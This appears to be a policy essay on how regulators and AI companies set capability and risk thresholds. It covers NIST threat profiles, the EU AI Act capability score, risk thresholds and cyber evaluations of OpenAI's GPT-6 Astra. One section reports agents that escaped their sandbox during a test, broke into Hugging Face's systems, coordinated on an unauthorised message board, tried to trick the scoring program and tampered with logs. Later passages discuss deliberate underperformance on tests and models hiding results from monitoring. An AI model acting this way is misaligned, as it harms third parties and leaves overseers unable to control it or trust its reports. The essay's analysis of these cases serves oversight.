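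NIST advises developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, and which of those tasks a model could help with. One capability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state could use automated flaw-finding in different ways. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates technical barriers, such as knowing how to fix a failed experiment, from operational ones, such as getting materials and equipment. It notes that a model that removes only the technical barriers may do limited harm. Musheno's ladder can obscure this, because it implies that every added rung brings the actor closer to the harm, even though one missing material may stop the project.

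But the NIST guidelines apply only to models that meet the 2023 executive order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", and that definition is based largely on what a model can do. NIST therefore uses capability to decide which models need attention, and uses the actor and setting to estimate how much risk each model adds.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the marginal-risk paper, go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with few exceptions, a question about safety is meaningful only if it specifies a context. They developed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The attacker might use a model to scan social media profiles, pick targets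 and write a personal message to each. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and the model never receives the malicious web page behind the link. A developer could therefore prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write ordinary emails.

On this view, the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email filters and browser warnings, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Proponents of the view accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

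### One model and three users

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of questions about failed laboratory experiments, and three users want to make and release a known pathogen. The figures below are invented.

| | Novice | Trained biologist | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | Internet access | Laboratory skills and some equipment | Specialists, facilities and money |
| What the model adds | Explanations and basic advice | Help outside the biologist's own specialty | Some saved time |
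| Still missing | Equipment, materials and practical skill | Some materials and a means of release | Almost nothing |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 25% | 91% |
| Added chance | 0.1 percentage points | 15 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The model's capability and its rank among other models are the same in every column, but the added risk per user is 150 times as great for the biologist as for the novice. The state laboratory is the most dangerous of the three, but it would be almost as dangerous without the model.

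The number of people who would try also matters, and NIST advises developers to consider it. If 1,000 novices, two biologists and one state laboratory tried, the model would add one expected success among the novices (1,000 × 0.001), 0.3 among the biologists (2 × 0.15) and 0.01 at the laboratory. The novices would account for most of the added risk, although each of them gains the least from the model. If suppliers then began screening orders for genetic material, and this halved the novices' chances of success both with and without the model, the same model would add only 0.5 expected successes among them.

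The order could change again with a different goal. Musheno describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed specially adapted models, expert staff and extensive laboratory work, so a similar ability would help a well-equipped laboratory far more than a novice. He also cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog's argument that AI could help states develop nuclear weapons if they already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors.

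Companies' thresholds partly reflect this view. OpenAI and Anthropic specify the actor when they distinguish between helping novices and replacing experts, and OpenAI specifies a baseline by comparing with the tools of 2021. Once a company has fixed both, it can test whether a model meets the threshold, for instance in trials that compare people with and without the model. "Dangerous" then describes a model in relation to a particular user and setting, rather than the model alone, but is still definite enough for a rule. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities doesn't specify a user.

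### A skill that serves both sides

Finding software flaws is the standard example of a dual-use ability, one that can serve both harmful and protective purposes. A model does the same work to find a flaw in a hospital's software whether an attacker or the hospital asks for it, but the attacker uses the result to break in and the hospital uses it to repair the software.

As an example of defensive use, Musheno cites a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 repairs. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that if a regulator called flaw-finding "dangerous" and developers trained models to refuse it, defenders would lose the tool while determined attackers could train their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather measure the balance between attack and defence in each field than offensive ability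 alone.

They repeat the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). It points out that automated tools have found flaws at a scale beyond any human for years, and that anyone could download them. Because defenders had the tools too, they became part of ordinary security work. But this paper concedes that AI "might once again upset the offense-defense balance". Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are at risk even if they have access to the same model, because they often lack the staff to run it and to find and repair flaws before someone exploits them.

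The label "high-impact" has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to reveal a harmful ability. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that many of the image models that can produce fake sexual images, an example Hacker and colleagues also use, run on a phone or laptop. The label also doesn't distinguish leading models whose skills mostly help defenders from those whose skills mostly help attackers.

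### Deciding before the users are known

Regulators who accept this view still often have to set rules before a model has any users, and the EU's duty to notify can begin before the model exists. A rule that depends on who actually uses the model would apply too late to guide decisions made at that stage. The Institute for Law & AI starts from the premise that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, and so can't wait to start until developers have built such systems.

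NIST's threat profiles are a partial answer, since developers can list likely users in advance, but the list will be incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework covers only known risks.

The problem is greatest for open models. A developer that releases the weights can no longer see how people use the model or recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Kapoor and colleagues accept all of this. A regulator therefore has to assume that anyone who can run an open model may use it, and a cautious regulator would judge the model by the worst user it could plausibly help. That brings the assessment close to a test of the model alone. A closed model could end up in the same position if someone stole its weights, which is why NIST includes theft in its guidelines.

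*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that many safety measures belong in the surrounding system, but argues that some work best in the model itself and that a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. This seems right for regulation too. Email filters can stop a phishing message whoever wrote it, but no filter can keep someone from running a downloaded model on a private computer.

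### When the model is the actor

All the examples so far involve a person who wants to cause harm. But in July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident that occurred while the company was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that separated them from the internet, then broke into parts of both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable research model that it had used only internally.

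The agents were trying to do well on the ExploitGym test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August, after two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, shared an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they developed a method of cheating that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

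No person was steering the models. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials revoked. OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (*OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI also says in its own account that the models acted against the goals of their tasks.

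Nobody would have predicted this from a list of likely users, because the model's only users were OpenAI's staff, who wanted to measure its skills, not attack another company. NIST's guidelines cover deliberate misuse and expressly exclude accidental harm, and the first step in the marginal-risk framework is to identify a malicious actor. In Musheno's picture, a person usually climbs the ladder with some help from a model. Here the model climbed most of it, which Musheno says can happen in some fields.

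The intrusion is also evidence against two predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expected human control to remain central, partly because a system would have to prove reliable in less critical settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions. An internal test is such a setting, and the agents did real damage from inside it. They also expected agents that pursue a single objective over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous", but the agents in this case were pursuing a test score and were effective enough to break into another company.

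The setting still explains much of what happened. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and its technical report states that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is the company's own judgment, and detecting the attack might not have stopped it. OpenAI also had chances to intervene. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour first appeared more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. According to Musheno, after agents caused an outage, the company noticed that they were exploiting shared systems, repaired the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents had rebuilt their communication channel. With closer monitoring,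 the same capability might have caused much less harm.

The intrusion undermines the claim that danger always depends on a human actor, but supports the claim that it depends on the setting. This evidence applies mainly to hacking, where an agent can do everything through a computer. A model with all the necessary biological knowledge would still need a person or an automated laboratory to handle the materials.

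The attack came days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes it as a real example of the kind of systemic risk the AI Act was designed to address. She quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had called for firm enforcement, who wants the EU's AI Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That would use a model's capability rank as a guide to danger. A highly capable model did drive the intrusion, but nobody has reported giving a weaker model the same test with the same reduced safeguards and shared systems, so the incident can't show how much of the danger came from the model's rank.

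## Can either threshold be written down and measured?

The AI Act allows the European Commission to use benchmarks to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but it doesn't name any benchmarks or set a score. In practice, the Commission relies on the training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a way to test the capabilities directly. Outside experts wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

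### One score from four benchmarks

They collected results for 33 models on four public benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond: hard questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5: the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval: fairly simple programming tasks

The full proposal adds two tests in which a model works as an agent, one on software repair and one on machine-learning engineering, but the worked example leaves them out.

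Principal component analysis turned the four results into one number. With only two benchmarks, each model could be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its MMLU-Pro score along the bottom and its GPQA-diamond score up the side. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. Principal component analysis finds the line along the length of the cloud, the direction in which the models differ most. A model's position along that line becomes its score. The method works the same way for four benchmarks, but in four dimensions.

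Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this position as general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation in their data. The score doesn't measure the other 31%, which consists of differences in profile, such as whether a model is stronger in mathematics or in programming.

Before looking for the line, they adjusted each benchmark for its average and its spread, so that a test with widely scattered results wouldn't dominate. The calculation for a new model then takes one line, with each benchmark result written as a fraction:

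Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

A score of 0 is the average for the 33 models. GPT-4o scored 0.99, and Hobbhahn and colleagues used this as an illustrative threshold for high-impact capabilities. Here is the calculation for two invented models, C and D:

| | Model C's result | Contribution | Model D's result | Contribution |
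|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (× 2.60) | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
| GPQA-diamond (× 3.27) | 0.50 | 1.64 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| MATH-level-5 (× 2.30) | 0.60 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| HumanEval (× 1.98) | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.88 | 1.74 |
| Constant | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | 1.37 | | 0.64 |

Model C is above the threshold and Model D is below it.

To save developers the cost of running every test, the proposal starts with three cheap screening tests. If a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the assessment ends and the model counts as not having high-impact capabilities. The next two screens require 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. Model D passes all three and fails only on the formula. In the real data, so did Mistral Large, which scored 0.94 on the formula.

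The screens could also exclude a strong model with uneven scores. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 90% on everything else would score 3.21, higher than any of the 33 models, but the first screen would exclude it. Such uneven scores are unlikely because benchmark results tend to rise together.

Once the benchmarks are on a common scale, their weights are almost equal, so an ordinary average would produce nearly the same ranking. By that measure, Model C scores 67.5%, GPT-4o 63.8% and Model D 60.5%, so the verdicts don't change. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a version of this average to any regulator who wants the simplest reasonable method.

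The ranking is also fairly stable. In a preliminary check, removing any one benchmark and recalculating left about 96% of model pairs in the same order.

None of the four benchmarks measures knowledge of weapons, skill at cyber attack or the ability to manipulate people, so a model could get the highest possible score, 4.90, before anyone had tested whether it was dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't claim that the score measures danger, and they point out that coding benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological abilities. Their formula measures the ranking in Article 3(64), as they intended, without any reference to harm.

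### Where to put the cut-off

The formula ranks models but can't determine where the leading group ends. That depends on the reference model, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the enforcement authority to choose. Nine of the 33 models have high-impact capabilities if the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do if it is o1-preview, a later OpenAI model that scored 2.79. By July 2025, the researchers thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

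The authority could take danger into account when choosing the reference model, because the proposal lets it weigh "legal, policy, and risk considerations". For example, it could pick the weakest model that had given testers real cause for concern. The formula would still rank models by general ability, but the cut-off would reflect evidence about harm.

The measure can also give a different result from the compute presumption. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, well below GPT-4o, although the Austrian regulator estimates that Meta trained it with nearly four times the compute that triggers the presumption.

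Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. At each update, the authority would move the threshold to fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. It would therefore need to know already which models were the most advanced, which is what the test is supposed to establish. The proposal makes the comparison precise, but someone must still judge which models belong in each group.

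Each update can also remove models from the class. If the authority raised the threshold from 0.99 to 2.79, Model C would no longer have high-impact capabilities, although its score would still be 1.37. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this, and they expect that in practice the threshold will only rise, because models keep improving.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval had reached this stage and that MMLU-Pro was close.

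GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight in the formula, was not saturated when they chose it, as the best of their 33 models scored 72%. By September 2026, according to dientuungdung.vn's *OpenAI tuyên bố kỷ nguyên AGI với GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI was reporting 96.0% for its new model GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 94.6% for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 2.3-point gap between Astra and Fable changes the formula's result by less than 0.08.

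GPQA-diamond would still not count as saturated under the one-point rule. Even if a regulator lowered the ceiling to 96% to allow for faulty questions, the third model would be 1.4 points below it. But the benchmark has already lost most of its usefulness for ranking the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol scores just above Claude Fable 5.1 on it, while on Terminal-Bench Science, another test in the same report, Fable scores 52.6% and Sol scores 22.4%.

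Harder benchmarks can replace the old ones, but they don't last long either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and describes the benchmark as saturated. The choice of benchmark also affects how models rank. Astra scores higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench Science but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge (57.2% against 65.0%).

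The original formula leaves little room for higher scores. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest of the 33 models, at 3.11. That is 1.79 below the maximum, a smaller gap than the 2.11 between GPT-4o and o3-mini. A regulator would have to derive new weights from new benchmarks, and old and new scores wouldn't be comparable unless someone retested the older models.

### Accidental and deliberate low scores

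A low score doesn't always mean a weak model. DeepSeek-R1 came third from last in the data, at −2.66, because it repeatedly used up its text allowance before submitting an answer. Pistillo notes that it reportedly performed comparably to o1. The data also give Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, 73% on MATH-level-5, against 48% for GPT-4o. This is probably a mistake or one of the few missing results that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated. They present the data as a demonstration with many known failures and say that a real version would have to be much more rigorous.

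Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but under this proposal a low score would free them from legal duties. A company could train its model to do worse on the tests, or test a capable model carelessly, for instance by giving an agent poor tools.

The screens make this easier. To bring Model C below 0.99 through the formula by lowering only its MMLU-Pro result, a company would have to reduce that result by about 15 points. But the model would fail the first screen if the result dropped just over five points, from 70% to just under 65%. The assessment would then end, and nobody would see the results on the other three tests.

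Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences:

- The regulator gives exact instructions for running each test.
- Companies may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical checks or whistleblowers could reveal violations.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the company's stated method, the regulator's result counts.

They also expect companies to worry about their reputations, because customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This deterrent is weaker than the others because a company could advertise results from its own, more generous test conditions and attribute the lower official score to the standard method.

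A model might also deliberately underperform. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra could hide deliberately worse results in tests where OpenAI had pushed it to evade monitoring.

### Thresholds in words

Mistakes and deliberate underperformance can also distort tests for dangerous capabilities. And most companies state their thresholds in words, so people can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has crossed one.

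OpenAI's 2023 threshold for CBRN weapons uses the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which evaluators could interpret differently. In a hypothetical trial, 50 novices with a model and 50 without it write plans for making a known biological agent. Graders mark the plans out of 10, and the average is 5 with the model and 4 without it, but no plan in either group would work. One evaluator might call this 25% improvement meaningful, while another might disagree because nobody came close to a weapon. They agree on every fact in the trial, but neither can use the policy to show that the other is wrong.

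Pistillo cites a UK government recommendation that companies define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. The 2023 wording does not meet this standard. Critics complained that some thresholds had no upper limit or were unfinished. Anthropic, for instance, was still defining the levels that would require its strongest safeguards. Because each company used its own terms, outsiders couldn't compare the companies' verdicts.

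Companies have since added detail about who receives the help and what kind of weapon is involved, but their current thresholds still depend on words such as "sufficient" and "significantly". The added detail does narrow the disagreement, because two evaluators who must both consider a person with an undergraduate science degree are at least assessing the same thing.

A company could replace the adjective with a number, for example by deciding that a model crosses the threshold if it doubles the share of novices who complete a task. Evaluators would then agree more often, but the company would need a reason for choosing double rather than triple. The right figure depends on how much harm would follow, which the trial doesn't measure.

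### Thresholds for risk

Another option is to set a limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone is willing to accept. For example, a company might set a maximum number of percentage points by which its model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

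Other industries already use numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of killing any one member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for every kind of harm, so a company can be equally strict about hacking and biological weapons. If it sets separate capability thresholds for each field, it may unknowingly accept far more risk in one field than in another. Risk thresholds can also account for how likely harm is. Companies that consider only whether a capability could lead to disaster may set their thresholds too low, because attackers may be unable to access the model or society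 may have improved its defences.

The problem is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons:

- There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend mostly on models and expert opinion.
- The worst outcomes are rare, and some may be of a kind that nobody has thought of.
- Researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail.
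- Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about attackers and about society's weaknesses.

Small disagreements about each stage of an attack can also multiply into a large disagreement about the whole. Suppose a biological attack has five stages, and two teams estimate an attacker's chance of completing each one with a model's help, given success in the earlier ones. If one team estimates 10% for each stage and the other 30%, their estimates for the whole attack are 0.001% (0.1⁵) and 0.243% (0.3⁵), a 243-fold difference. With a limit of 0.01%, the model passes by the first team's estimate and fails by a wide margin by the second's.

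A company that estimates its own risk also has an incentive to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor can control the overall estimate. This would make manipulation harder, but honest errors would still multiply across the stages.

Even with good estimates, people would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of fields with decades of experience, in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

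Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much added risk is acceptable. It would then work out how a model could cause harm and estimate how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and the company would test its models against it. They also want companies to consider expert judgment and principles of safe design, because the risk estimates are too unreliable to be the only basis for the threshold.

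This makes each decision about a model easier, because the company only has to test for a skill. But the threshold is still uncertain. If the estimate behind it was wrong by a factor of 243, testing the skill accurately won't correct it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI applied a threshold written in words to GPT-6 Astra. To reach the Critical cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model acting alone must be able either to exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems or to carry out a novel attack when given a general goal. The framework doesn't tie either condition to a test score.

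OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and the views of experts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical. The company still immediately introduced stricter security controls, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements.

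On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met it.

Some of OpenAI's evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at the lower High level, scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Even a perfect score doesn't meet the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training (contamination).

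The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The flaws became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's April knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The strongest evidence came from tests led by experts. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

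These results show that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is less clear that they show it can do so at "all severity levels" and in "many" critical systems. OpenAI described attacks on a browser and its JavaScript software and on an operating system, but didn't explain how many systems would be enough. In its short summary of the finding, OpenAI referred to "many well-protected systems" and left out both "critical" and the severity levels. An OpenAI vice president used almost the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A stricter reader could have concluded from the same evidence that Astra was close to the threshold but had not clearly met it.

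OpenAI also applied the threshold to its own model. Its framework gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own leaders. In this case they chose the more cautious reading, even though it meant delays and extra safeguards. A company under more commercial pressure could choose the other reading without breaking its own rules.

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike in its earlier tests, AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to discover. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models reached the goal in every completed run (11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

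This result supports OpenAI's decision, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* also reports. It is especially relevant to the condition about novel attacks, because AISI gave the models a goal but no hints. It also separates Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's two levels do.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a setup error in the test gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no passwords. No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The test therefore shows what the models could do once inside a network of this kind, but it is weaker evidence that they could break in from outside or evade human defenders.

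Tests of harmful skills can become saturated too. Experts spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber test Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it at the first attempt, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain difficult for much longer. Saturation is a smaller problem for a threshold based on harm than for a ranking. If a test represents a serious attack well, a model that passes it every time has shown the dangerous skill, whether or not other models pass it too. Testers need a harder test only to find out whether a model has reached a higher level.

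The announcement of 7 August suggests a way to use a threshold that nobody can measure exactly. A company can require safeguards as soon as it can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI had taken a similar approach in 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology. Evaluators may still disagree about whether a model could have reached the threshold, but their mistakes would then tend towards caution.

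### Ease of measurement and relevance to harm

High-impact capabilities are easier to measure than dangerous ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days. The calculation afterwards takes a minute, and two people with the same results and the same reference model will reach the same conclusion. Anyone who can pay to use a model can repeat the tests, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the company's figures.

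Dangerous capabilities take more work to measure. Building the Zero Energy network took months, although a successful run on it then had a median cost of only $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Testers also need a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the company can provide, and someone has to judge whether the results match the wording of the threshold.

The extra work produces more information about harm. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 1.4 points on GPQA-diamond, or about 0.05 in the formula. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. The formula's other benchmarks might show a larger difference, but no combination of the four scores would reveal that one of the models could take over a company's network by itself.

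Koessler and colleagues order the possible measures from training compute to a model's capabilities to risk. Each is harder to assess than the one before it, but more relevant to what people fear. The general score belongs between compute and tests of harmful skills. Unlike compute, it measures what a model can do, but it leaves out the abilities that Recital 110 of the AI Act lists as reasons for concern.

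Fakti.bg reports that after the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to fix flaws within hours, remove unnecessary internet connections and review any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. A hospital could not have worked out from a general score of 4.5 that it needed to take any of these steps.

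## Does general capability predict harmful capability?

If the models with the best general scores were also the best at hacking, weapons biology and persuasion, a regulator could find most of the dangerous models by ranking all models on their general scores. Pistillo and Stix's assumption would then work in practice, whatever the definitions say. But the ranking would pick out the wrong models if general scores had little relation to harmful capabilities. Some researchers have compared scores across many models, while others have tested one field at a time, measuring what a model, or a person using one, can do.

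### Scores across many models

The strongest evidence of a link between general and harmful capability is more than two years old. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety tests measure safety or just general ability. They used principal component analysis, as Hobbhahn and colleagues did a year later, to combine results from 12 ordinary benchmarks into one general score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared these scores with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

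Ren and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between general score and hazardous knowledge was 0.88 for biology, 0.86 for cyber and 0.81 for chemistry. They report these as negative numbers because they scored WMDP so that more hazardous knowledge counts as less safety. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model with the higher general score also has more hazardous knowledge in 81 to 85 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance.

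Training compute predicted hazardous knowledge about as well, with correlations of 0.91 for biology, 0.86 for cyber and 0.83 for chemistry among the 21 models with available compute estimates. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

But WMDP tests knowledge, and a model that has learned more biology in general will also know more of the dangerous kind. A correlation with knowledge is therefore easier to get than one with the ability to carry out an attack. The models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of early 2024, while a regulator has to compare models near the top, where the differences are smaller. If the leading models' general scores were spread only a quarter as widely as those of the whole group, a correlation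 of 0.88 across the group would drop to about 0.42 among the leaders, even if the underlying relationship were the same.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found a similar pattern in biology, where the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Two of the four parts of its safety score are inverted results from tests of hazardous knowledge, so a capable model loses points for knowing more. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' result but adds little about how the models behave.

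Studies of behaviour find much weaker links. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of about 0.10 between how safely models behaved in its tests and their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was among the most willing to use harmful skills, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less willing. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attempts to get around their safeguards.

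These results concern how models behave rather than what they know, so they don't contradict *Safetywashing*. But they do support Vanschoren's point that general scores don't measure propensity.

Hazardous knowledge may not be a single quantity either. *FUSE* (2026) scored 12 models on their knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry, their defences against harmful requests and the severity of their harmful answers. Knowledge correlated with defence at 0.56 and with severity at 0.47, but with only 12 models neither figure is statistically reliable.

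*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. Across the first nine models tested, one safety test for AI agents had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but across 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. The nine-model result alone would have suggested that the safety test mostly measured general ability. *Safetywashing* used a larger sample of 26 models, but many came from the same few families, so they were not 26 independent pieces of evidence.

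### Cyber

AISI measures progress in hacking with time horizons, as METR does for other tasks, but uses the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, not half. Its tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

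For software engineering in general, AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Hacking and ordinary programming have therefore improved at nearly the same rate. A shared underlying ability would explain this, but so could developers working on both skills. The estimates are also rough, because AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show how much further its ability extends.

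AISI also uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out a whole attack after gaining initial access. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

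AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. The improvement between versions may be chance, since two equally good versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time with only ten attempts each. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of progress. The earlier version never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

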